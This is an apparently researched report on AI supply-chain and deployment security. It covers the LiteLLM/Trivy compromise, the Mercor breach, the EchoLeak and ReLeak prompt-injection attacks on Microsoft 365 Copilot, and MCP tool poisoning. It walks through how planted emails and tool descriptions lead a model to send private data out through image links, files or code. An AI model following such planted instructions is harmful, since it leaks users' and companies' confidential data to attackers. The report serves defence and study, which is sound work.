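Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which the installer also downloads. A package can specify either an exact version of a dependency or a range of versions. If it specifies a range, the installer normally chooses the newest version allowed, so a developer can receive new code from people they have never heard of.

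Much of this is automated. A build pipeline automatically tests a program, scans it for faults and publishes it, often every time a developer changes the code. Many pipelines run on temporary machines that start empty, so they download the program's dependencies again each time. If a popular package has a malicious new version, thousands of pipelines may install it within an hour. Pipelines are also good targets for credential theft, because they need credentials to publish their results.

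### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, traces the attack to late February in its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers exploited a configuration error in Trivy's pipeline on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and stole a token with broad rights. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took a few days, and the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

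On 19 March the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with the necessary permissions can move it. Pipelines that had used the same version tag for years therefore ran the attacker's code. The malware stole credentials before running the real scan, so the results looked normal. The malicious release was available for about three hours and the redirected trivy-action tags for about twelve.

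LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy automatically, without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name two other causes of the compromise: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those tokens, although it didn't need them.

With the stolen tokens, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even during installation. Both versions collected cloud credentials, server keys, passwords and environment variables, and sent them to the attacker.

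The malware used on Trivy contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security finds the group's involvement plausible because the code resembles TeamPCP's earlier tools, but notes that the name could be a false flag.

### When it happened, and for how long

The malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, as does a lawsuit it describes. That date probably belongs to Telnyx, a telephone software package hit in the same campaign, because Datadog Security Labs lists LiteLLM under 24 March and Telnyx under 27 March.

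Sources disagree on how long the compromised versions were online. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat that figure. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the time online at about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

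PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is the most credible, since PyPI took the versions offline. It received the first malware report 79 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed. The download count of 119,000 also fits the longer window. People and pipelines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would give 68,000 downloads even if every installer had picked a malicious version. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI estimates from this that 40–50% of installations had no fixed version.

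Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one pipeline can download a package many times in an hour and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server.

A programming error exposed the attack. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until the computer ran out of resources. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes how an engineer investigating a frozen laptop found the malware with the help of Claude Code. Without this error, the compromised versions might have stayed online much longer.

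FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, to see which versions each would accept:

| Rule for LiteLLM's version | Packages | Accepted a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, set too high | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum version below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

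In total, 88% would have accepted one. The true reach was wider, because other packages depend on these in turn.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. In early April it confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it but would not say whether anyone had taken data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. By then a group calling itself Lapsus$ had published samples. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the samples included what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

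It is uncertain who broke in. Researchers quoted by Nolan believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. According to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, others pointed out that several criminal groups now use the Lapsus$ name, and thought TeamPCP or an affiliate was more likely responsible.

Mercor finished its investigation in June. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, acknowledges that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The letter calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, but that describes Trivy. The access lasted for days after PyPI removed the malicious versions, because removing a package does not revoke the credentials it has already stolen.

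Mercor plays down the damage in its public statement (2026). Claims about how much damage was done come mainly from the attackers and from legal complaints against the company, including the one summarised in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*.

| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No figure | About 4 terabytes |
| Experts' data | Personal data of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | Social Security numbers, interview recordings and identity documents, with more than 40,000 people affected |
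| Company data | No details | 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data |
| Customers' data | Very limited impact | Possibly details of how AI laboratories train their models |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million, which a company might well call a very limited subset. Mercor also says no employee data was affected, but its experts are contractors, so that statement does not cover their records.

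The possible loss of training methods worried the laboratories most. Mercor's projects can reveal what data a laboratory selects and how it wants experts to mark answers, and Mercor works for several competing laboratories. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by WIRED, wrote that such details may have leaked, but nobody has confirmed this.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that the company had paused its work with Mercor, and Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended it. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In June Mercor said all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor no longer counted Meta among them. The breach did not deter investors for long. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation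 and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reported talks that would double Mercor's valuation.

The first known lawsuit was filed on 1 April, and by 23 April there were at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some of the allegations concern Mercor's ordinary business more than its security. The plaintiffs say the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor disputes the claims.

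### The stolen archive

In August the security company Hudson Rock said it had obtained an archive of data collected by the LiteLLM malware. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the archive contains 433,909 files and totals 153 gigabytes. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 of the archive's records, each a dump of data from a pipeline machine, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, counted nearly 2,500 organisations in a set of about 434,000 files.

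Some reports treat the number of files as the number of pipelines, which the sources don't support. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. But a pipeline that runs repeatedly can produce many files, and the matched dumps average 48 per domain. The number of files is also more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded.

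The number of domains is also only an approximate count of companies. Hudson Rock traced one dump to an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers named in the dump belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many other files contain working material such as database passwords but nothing that identifies the owner, so some organisations may be exposed without knowing it.

CloudSEK stresses that its figures measure exposure, not confirmed breaches. A company appears in the archive if the malware copied its credentials. Only the company can check, from its own access logs, whether anyone then used them. If it cancelled them in March, the copies are useless. But the security researcher Kevin Beaumont describes a large American technology company that claimed to have replaced all of its exposed credentials. Beaumont tested them, as the company's rules for outside researchers allowed, and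 almost all still worked.

### Downloaded models that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but PyTorch, a leading library for training models, has traditionally saved models in a format that can also contain instructions. This format, pickle, is Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding an object, and one of those steps can call a function unrelated to the model. Loading the file runs these steps with the user's access rights, before the model has processed any text. Security companies have repeatedly found malicious model files on Hugging Face, and another malicious repository was discovered there in May 2026.

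Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids this. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, so the loading program has nothing to execute. Since early 2025, PyTorch has also restricted by default which functions a pickle file can call. This is less reliable than using a format that contains no instructions, and researchers found a way around an earlier version of the restriction.

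A safe format protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading library runs if the user allows it. A safetensors file can also still hold a model with a backdoor. The model builder's other software is a risk too. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Mistral AI's Python library, one other PyPI package and over 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack, LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

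### Which defences would have broken the chain

The attackers had to get from Trivy into LiteLLM's pipeline, and then from LiteLLM into its users' machines. Stopping them at either step would have protected companies such as Mercor.

| Defence | Trivy to LiteLLM | LiteLLM to its users |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day waiting period | Yes, for a new release | Yes |
| Checking signatures | Probably not | Only if users required proof of the official build process |
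| Bill of materials | No | No, but faster clean-up |
| Isolated builds | Yes | Smaller loss |

**Pinning** means telling the installer exactly what to fetch. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, had pinned dependencies and was unaffected. Pinning to a version number was enough to protect LiteLLM's users, because the attacker added new versions and left the old ones alone. It did not protect users of trivy-action, where the attacker changed what the old version tags pointed to. A hash of the code would have exposed that change. However, users who had pinned trivy-action to a commit (a saved state of the code) from before April 2025 could still receive the malware, because their clean copy fetched another Trivy component by its tag.

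A lock file records the version and hashes of every dependency of a program. It protects the developer's own builds, but not people who install the developer's package separately. Pinned software also misses security fixes until somebody updates it, and updating at the wrong moment can still bring in malware. PyPI therefore recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new version. Both malicious releases were gone well within that time. A waiting period would not have helped with the redirected tags, because the attacker had given them the dates of the original releases. It also depends on somebody else finding the malware before the period ends, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

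**Signing** lets a user check who produced a file, but a hijacked build process can produce a genuine signature. Trivy's own pipeline built version 0.69.4, and the advisory's list of malicious files includes an entry labelled as its signature. The advisory therefore tells users to check a signature's date as well as its validity. The LiteLLM attacker instead bypassed the official pipeline. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones issued to a named pipeline, and can attach a record of where a release was built. The malicious versions would have lacked that record, but an installer that never checks for it would still have accepted them. LiteLLM has since adopted the system.

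A **software bill of materials** lists every component of a program with its version. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets and where they came from. Neither would have blocked this attack, since a list can't show that a newly published version is malicious. Afterwards, a company with such lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in minutes. It might still have missed some exposure, because a list of what is in the finished product often leaves out the tools that built it, such as Trivy, and many of the infected machines were temporary and no longer existed. For those machines, the company needs its build logs.

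**Isolated builds** would have addressed the main fault at LiteLLM, because the malicious Trivy could not have read the publishing tokens from a separate environment. Dholakia and Jaff have since planned separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing. Short-lived tokens alone might not have been enough, because malware in the same environment as the publishing step could perhaps have requested one. Aqua's commercial product offers some evidence that isolation works. Aqua builds it on separate systems, reviews new Trivy code before adding it, and reports no sign that the attack reached it.

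LiteLLM's users could have isolated their builds too, by keeping credentials off machines that install outside packages and blocking those machines from contacting unknown servers. Keys with narrower permissions, as in the Fireworks cases, would have limited what attackers could do with any the malware found. Developers can take similar precautions with a downloaded model by pinning it to a hash, choosing safetensors, refusing any bundled code and first loading it on a machine with no credentials or internet access.

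## Deployment and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An ordinary email can be enough to attack an AI assistant that is already in use, whereas the LiteLLM attackers needed stolen tokens and malicious code. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. If a stranger emailed an employee who later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could send internal data to the stranger without the employee clicking on anything.

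In its one-sentence advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft calls the flaw "Ai command injection". Its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's machines, so customers had no update to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

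### How Copilot finds its material

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its prompt, so Copilot needs the employee's own documents to answer a question about, for example, last month's agreement with a supplier. It gets them by retrieval, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from the full prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's account of the flaw, lists the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats among the places Copilot searched.

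Many search programs of this kind convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the question the same way and return the passages whose numbers are closest to it. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, but Ravia assumed it works similarly. Such a search ranks passages by subject and ignores who wrote them, so a stranger's email can end up in the prompt next to a confidential contract. The researchers' email covered several routine office subjects, so Copilot retrieved it for more questions.

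### From an email to an outside server

The attack had four steps:

1. The email arrived in the employee's mailbox. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injections, but the email never mentioned AI and appeared to address its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
2. The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with private documents.
3. The model treated part of the email as instructions. It picked out sensitive information from its prompt and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
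4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, as browsers do automatically. The request carried the information to the attacker's server.

Two more safeguards should have prevented the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some link formats. The Copilot page also let the browser load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own server. The researchers could also stop Copilot from citing the email, and the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

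This is the confused deputy problem again. The stranger had no right to read the files, but Copilot did.

### Why Microsoft could not simply clean the email

The EchoLeak record classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise "special elements" before passing text to another component. That description fits SQL injection better than it fits an attack by email on a language model, which receives instructions and data in one stream. Any ordinary sentence can work as an instruction, so Microsoft could not remove all text that resembles an instruction without also removing much of what colleagues write to each other.

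The faults in the last step were more conventional, and a programmer can fix them by adding a missing link format to a filter or taking a domain off a list. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips such links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This blocks a known route for leaking data but does not stop the model from following instructions in an email. In March 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which has the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak in GCVE (2026).

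### Three conditions for a leak

EchoLeak depended on three things being present together: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

| Condition | In EchoLeak | How to remove it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's emails, files and chats | Let the assistant use only public material | Most of the reason to have an office assistant |
| Untrusted content | An email from outside | Leave outside emails out of the search | Answers about customers and suppliers |
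| A way out | The address of an image | Block every request to outside servers | Web images, link previews and some connected services |

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the attack. Without private data the attacker has nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't give the model instructions, and without a way to send data out the stolen data stays inside the company. However, private data and untrusted content have to be kept apart for the whole conversation. Ravia notes that the attack could reach the entire chat history, so keeping a contract and an outside email out of the same search is not enough if both are in the same chat.

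Blocking the channel through which data can leave prevents a leak, but a malicious email could still make the assistant give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. Internal and external content are also hard to keep separate, because an employee may save a supplier's document in a shared folder, where it looks like internal material.

Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. But most companies want an assistant with all three features, so developers try to make the combination safer. They can train the model to resist malicious instructions, filter its input, or design the surrounding system to limit what untrusted text can influence.

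### Training models to resist

Leading models now resist most fixed attacks, in which the planted text stays the same whatever the model does. An adaptive attacker revises the text after each failure. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 100 invented tasks. In one, an assistant books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking confirmation tries to make it record someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 320 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks in which every attempt failed:

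| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models. Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to mislead than the others, but its score depends on the attacker. When the agents ran on weaker Gemini models, it resisted the first 150 attempts in every task. A model that looks safe today may therefore do worse once attackers have better models.

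Google's models might do better in practice, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate defences around them. The planted goals were also harmless, and a model might have refused dangerous ones. But a determined attacker could make many more than 320 attempts by buying the same assistant and practising on a private account before emailing anyone. The experiment measured only resistance, so it does not show whether the extra training made the models less useful.

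Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They collected prompt injections that a web-browsing agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.5–4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against five other models. None of these models is among the newest. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer worked more often than those that had to make it change something, such as a file (41% compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 5). EchoLeak was the easier kind, because a particular answer was enough to send the data out.

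### Detection filters

A filter examines text before the model acts on it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Web pages contain many harmless instructions, such as "click here to continue", so false alarms are common. The best general model that Chen and colleagues tested as a detector, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 14–15% of clean pages. They then trained a small specialised detector on part of their collection and tested it on the rest. When it read a page's HTML, it flagged 1.35% of clean pages and caught about 98% of the injections.

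Even that error rate causes many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, then among 100,000 pages the detector would catch 98 of the 100 injections and flag about 1,350 clean pages, so roughly 14 would be blocked for every real attack. The error rate could be higher on websites unlike those in the collection.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the classification test. Having the assistant's model check its input in a separate step could therefore catch some attacks that it would otherwise follow.

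*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a published filter, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using DeepSeek-v4-Pro. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, presumably because it blocked harmless text that the agent needed. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time without a filter, so the drop in completed tasks was large for the protection gained.

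### Designs that restrict untrusted text

The third approach assumes that some injections will mislead a model and limits what the misled model can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the best-known example, CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL uses two models. One, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools and can't give the planner instructions.

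If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's emails to be sent to a manager, the planner decides on the steps before either model has read an email. A planted sentence can therefore distort the summary but cannot add a step that searches the company's files. It could still corrupt a value the program uses later, such as an address taken from an email. To address this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and ordinary code checks the labels before each action. An EchoLeak-style request would fail this check if the attacker's server was not among the permitted readers.

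*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model when CaMeL's checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. In the same paper, a newer design called RANDORI had near-perfect security and was about as useful as an unprotected agent.

*CapLite* (2026) compares five designs on small language models, which complete fewer tasks than leading models do. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used more than three times as many text tokens as an unprotected agent. The table gives the results for all five, with approximate completion rates for the first two:

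| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27% | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

The designs that completed more tasks also let more attacks through. CapLite comes out well, but these are its own developers' tests.

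Adaptive attackers may have less advantage over this kind of defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which allows an agent to take only the actions its task requires. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adapted one 2.6%. But the adapted attack was a single handwritten template, which is a much weaker test than 320 attempts by a group of AI agents.

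The approach also works less well for some jobs. *INFUSE* (2026) tested coding agents, which write free-form commands instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. Progent reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified version of CaMeL reduced usefulness less but barely reduced successful attacks. Of the added defences tested, only training the model measurably improved security. The study did not test the full CaMeL design, so this result doesn't rule it out for coding.

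No design can fully protect a user who tells an assistant to do whatever a document says. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, two attacks got past CaMeL's separation of the two models when the checks were off, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. *AutoDojo* found a similar pattern in banking tasks with an older, undefended model. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 14% when the request was fully specified. A company can therefore reduce its risk by giving its assistant narrower tasks.

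### ReLeak, eighteen months later

On 3 December 2026 the researchers who had found EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email from outside that Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the ways out:

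- Copilot put private data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched it.
- Copilot created a document with a link containing the data. Microsoft's background systems later opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had designed the environment for running code to have no outside connection.

The first closely resembles EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. The other two rely on Copilot's ability to create files and run code, and filtering its answers would not stop either. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the document route could send out data even after the chat had ended. Each new feature can create another way for data to leave, so blocking outgoing connections from every part of the system is safer than searching answers for suspicious links.

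The researchers had also changed their methods, using AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Attackers could presumably automate this work as well. The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, although the title of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) suggests a criminal operation.

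Two attacks besides ReLeak also showed that the problem had persisted. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, January 2026) covered a one-click attack from the security company Varonis that worked on the consumer version but did not affect business customers. In June, Varonis published a one-click attack that worked on the business version and could steal emails, meeting details and login codes, according to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026). Microsoft has fixed the individual routes, but outside text can still direct the assistant.

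### Model servers left open to the internet

Some deployments have a much simpler fault. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machine needs a serving program to receive questions over a network and return the model's answers. If the program accepts requests from any internet address without requiring a credential, a stranger can use the model without having to trick it.

The stranger might run up the owner's computing bill or send so many requests that employees can't use the model. If the server also searches company documents, the stranger may be able to ask for their contents.

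*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or network addresses that accept requests. Only 2% of them, about 735, used HTTP authentication, which requires a credential before the server responds.

The remaining 36,000 may not all have been open to everyone, because some programs show a page to any visitor but require a login before the model will answer. One server can have several endpoints, and internet scans also pick up test machines and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Mysterium VPN also sells privacy software and benefits from publicity about exposed systems. Its count suggests that the fault is common, but nobody can convert it into a number of companies or usable models without knowing how the company identified endpoints and removed duplicates.

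Unlike prompt injection, this fault can be fixed completely with familiar measures. The owner can make the server accept connections only from the company's network, require a credential for every request, and scan the company's own internet addresses for forgotten servers.

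## Interoperability and the Model Context Protocol

Much of the data Copilot searched in EchoLeak was in Microsoft's own programs. Other AI applications have to connect to calendars, databases and payment services that belong to different companies. Many now do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted almost half a billion monthly downloads of their main software libraries. Automated builds inflate such counts, but MCP is clearly in wide use.

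### One request from start to finish

MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application that a person uses. A server is a program that offers functions, called tools, such as one that creates an appointment. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server. MCP standardises those messages, so a host can use a server even if the server's developers don't know that the host exists. The host controls what the user sees and which tools the model may use, while the server's code determines what each tool does.

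Suppose the employer has connected its hiring tool to an outside calendar service, and a recruiter asks the tool to invite the best candidate to an interview:

| Step | What happens | What crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login | The recruiter approves the connection, and the client receives an access token | The client opens a login address that the server supplied |
| 2. List | The client asks which tools the server offers and receives their names, descriptions and input formats | The calendar company's text enters the model's prompt |
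| 3. Choice | The model reads the request, the descriptions and the CV, then picks a tool and fills in its input | The candidate's text can influence the choice |
| 4. Call | The recruiter confirms, and the client sends the call with the token | The employer's data goes to the calendar company, which receives a command from software it does not control |
| 5. Result | The server checks the token, creates the appointment and returns a result | Text from the calendar, including other people's invitations, enters the prompt |

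The call runs with the recruiter's permissions. If the recruiter can delete the whole team's appointments, a misled model may be able to delete them too, unless the token grants fewer permissions than the recruiter's login.

Some servers run on the user's computer instead. The main security boundary is then at installation, which gives a stranger's code access to the user's files, as installing any PyPI package does.

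### Asana: data from other organisations

Asana, which sells project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show users data from other organisations. The security company UpGuard, which quotes Asana's notices, believes the bug was there from the start, so the exposure may have lasted 34 days.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. It could have exposed tasks, comments and uploaded files, but only those the affected MCP user had permission to open. No outsider had broken in. The estimate counts customers whose data others could have seen, so the number whose data was actually seen may be lower.

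Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June. Lyons, a journalist at The Register, reports that the service returned the next day and that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. Any online service with many customers has to check, on every request, whose data it may return. MCP can carry a valid token to the server, but it cannot ensure that the server's code applies the token correctly. Asana ran the only copy of the server, so the fix was simple to distribute.

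### mcp-remote: a client that trusted the server

mcp-remote is a free program that lets an AI application built for local servers use remote ones. On 9 July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514. In its JFrog (2025) announcement, the company warned that connecting to a malicious server could give an attacker complete control of the user's computer.

The fault was in the login step, when the server sends the client a web address to open. According to Blackcastle's *CVE-2025-6514*, mcp-remote passed this address unchecked to another program, which used the operating system to open it. A malicious server could therefore send text that the computer would run as a command. Windows users faced the greatest risk, while attackers had less control on macOS and Linux. According to SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*, someone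 who could intercept the connection might also replace the address sent by a legitimate server.

RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025) reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. As with LiteLLM, the download count is not the number of people at risk, and most servers are not malicious. MITRE's official vulnerability record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation at the time of publication.

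BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI Systems to compromise* lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as vulnerable and 0.1.16 as the fixed version. Users of mcp-remote had to install the fix themselves, unlike Asana's customers.

### Tool poisoning: instructions in a description

A model needs a description of each tool to determine when to use it. In tool poisoning, the description also contains instructions for the model. For example, a calculator's description might contain an instruction to read a file of passwords first and include its contents in the calculation. This prompt injection occurs in step 2, before the model has called any tool.

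The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but gives no number of victims. *MCP Tool Poisoning* (2025), a researcher's account of related experiments, notes that applications typically hide tool descriptions from users, so they may approve a tool without seeing the text the model will read.

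The programmer Willison describes two variations. A server can offer a harmless tool, then change it once the user has approved it. A malicious server can also interfere with a trusted one, because the model reads both servers' descriptions together. The calculator's description could include an instruction to send a copy of every calendar invitation to another address, even if the calendar company had done nothing wrong.

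Overt tool poisoning seems to be rare. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers from MCP's official registry and found no cases. However, the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it could have missed disguised instructions.

No single update can fix tool poisoning, because the model has to read the tool descriptions. A host can show users the full description, store a hash of it and ask for approval again if it changes. This protects against a description that becomes malicious after approval, but not against one that was malicious from the start and that the user didn't read carefully, or against instructions in a tool's results.

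### What the specification requires

Asana and the developer of mcp-remote could correct their code without any change to MCP. Most known MCP vulnerabilities can be fixed the same way. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 vulnerability records and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. Most of the 24 were familiar faults, such as running input as a command or letting a caller open files outside the permitted folder, and they occurred in servers, clients and software libraries. Tool poisoning, by contrast, comes from a feature of the protocol.

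Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026) says that developers may leave authorisation out, so a server need not require a login. It also says that remote servers which support authorisation should use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without giving it the password. When a server does so, the client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. OAuth 2.1 is mandatory only for servers that use MCP's authorisation system, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) says that the latest revision "mandates" it.

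The rules on consent are weaker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states as a principle that hosts must obtain the user's consent before they share data or call a tool, but it also states that MCP cannot enforce this. The "must" in this principle is in lower case, and the specification makes the word binding only in capital letters. The formal instruction is that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications, which leaves them to decide what a user sees and whether one click can approve many calls.

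The first version of the Model Context Protocol set no authentication requirements for remote servers (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduced OAuth for authorisation and labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The server supplies those labels, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only.

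The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to name the intended server when requesting a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made it easier for applications to request extra permissions when they need them, so they have less reason to request everything at the first login.

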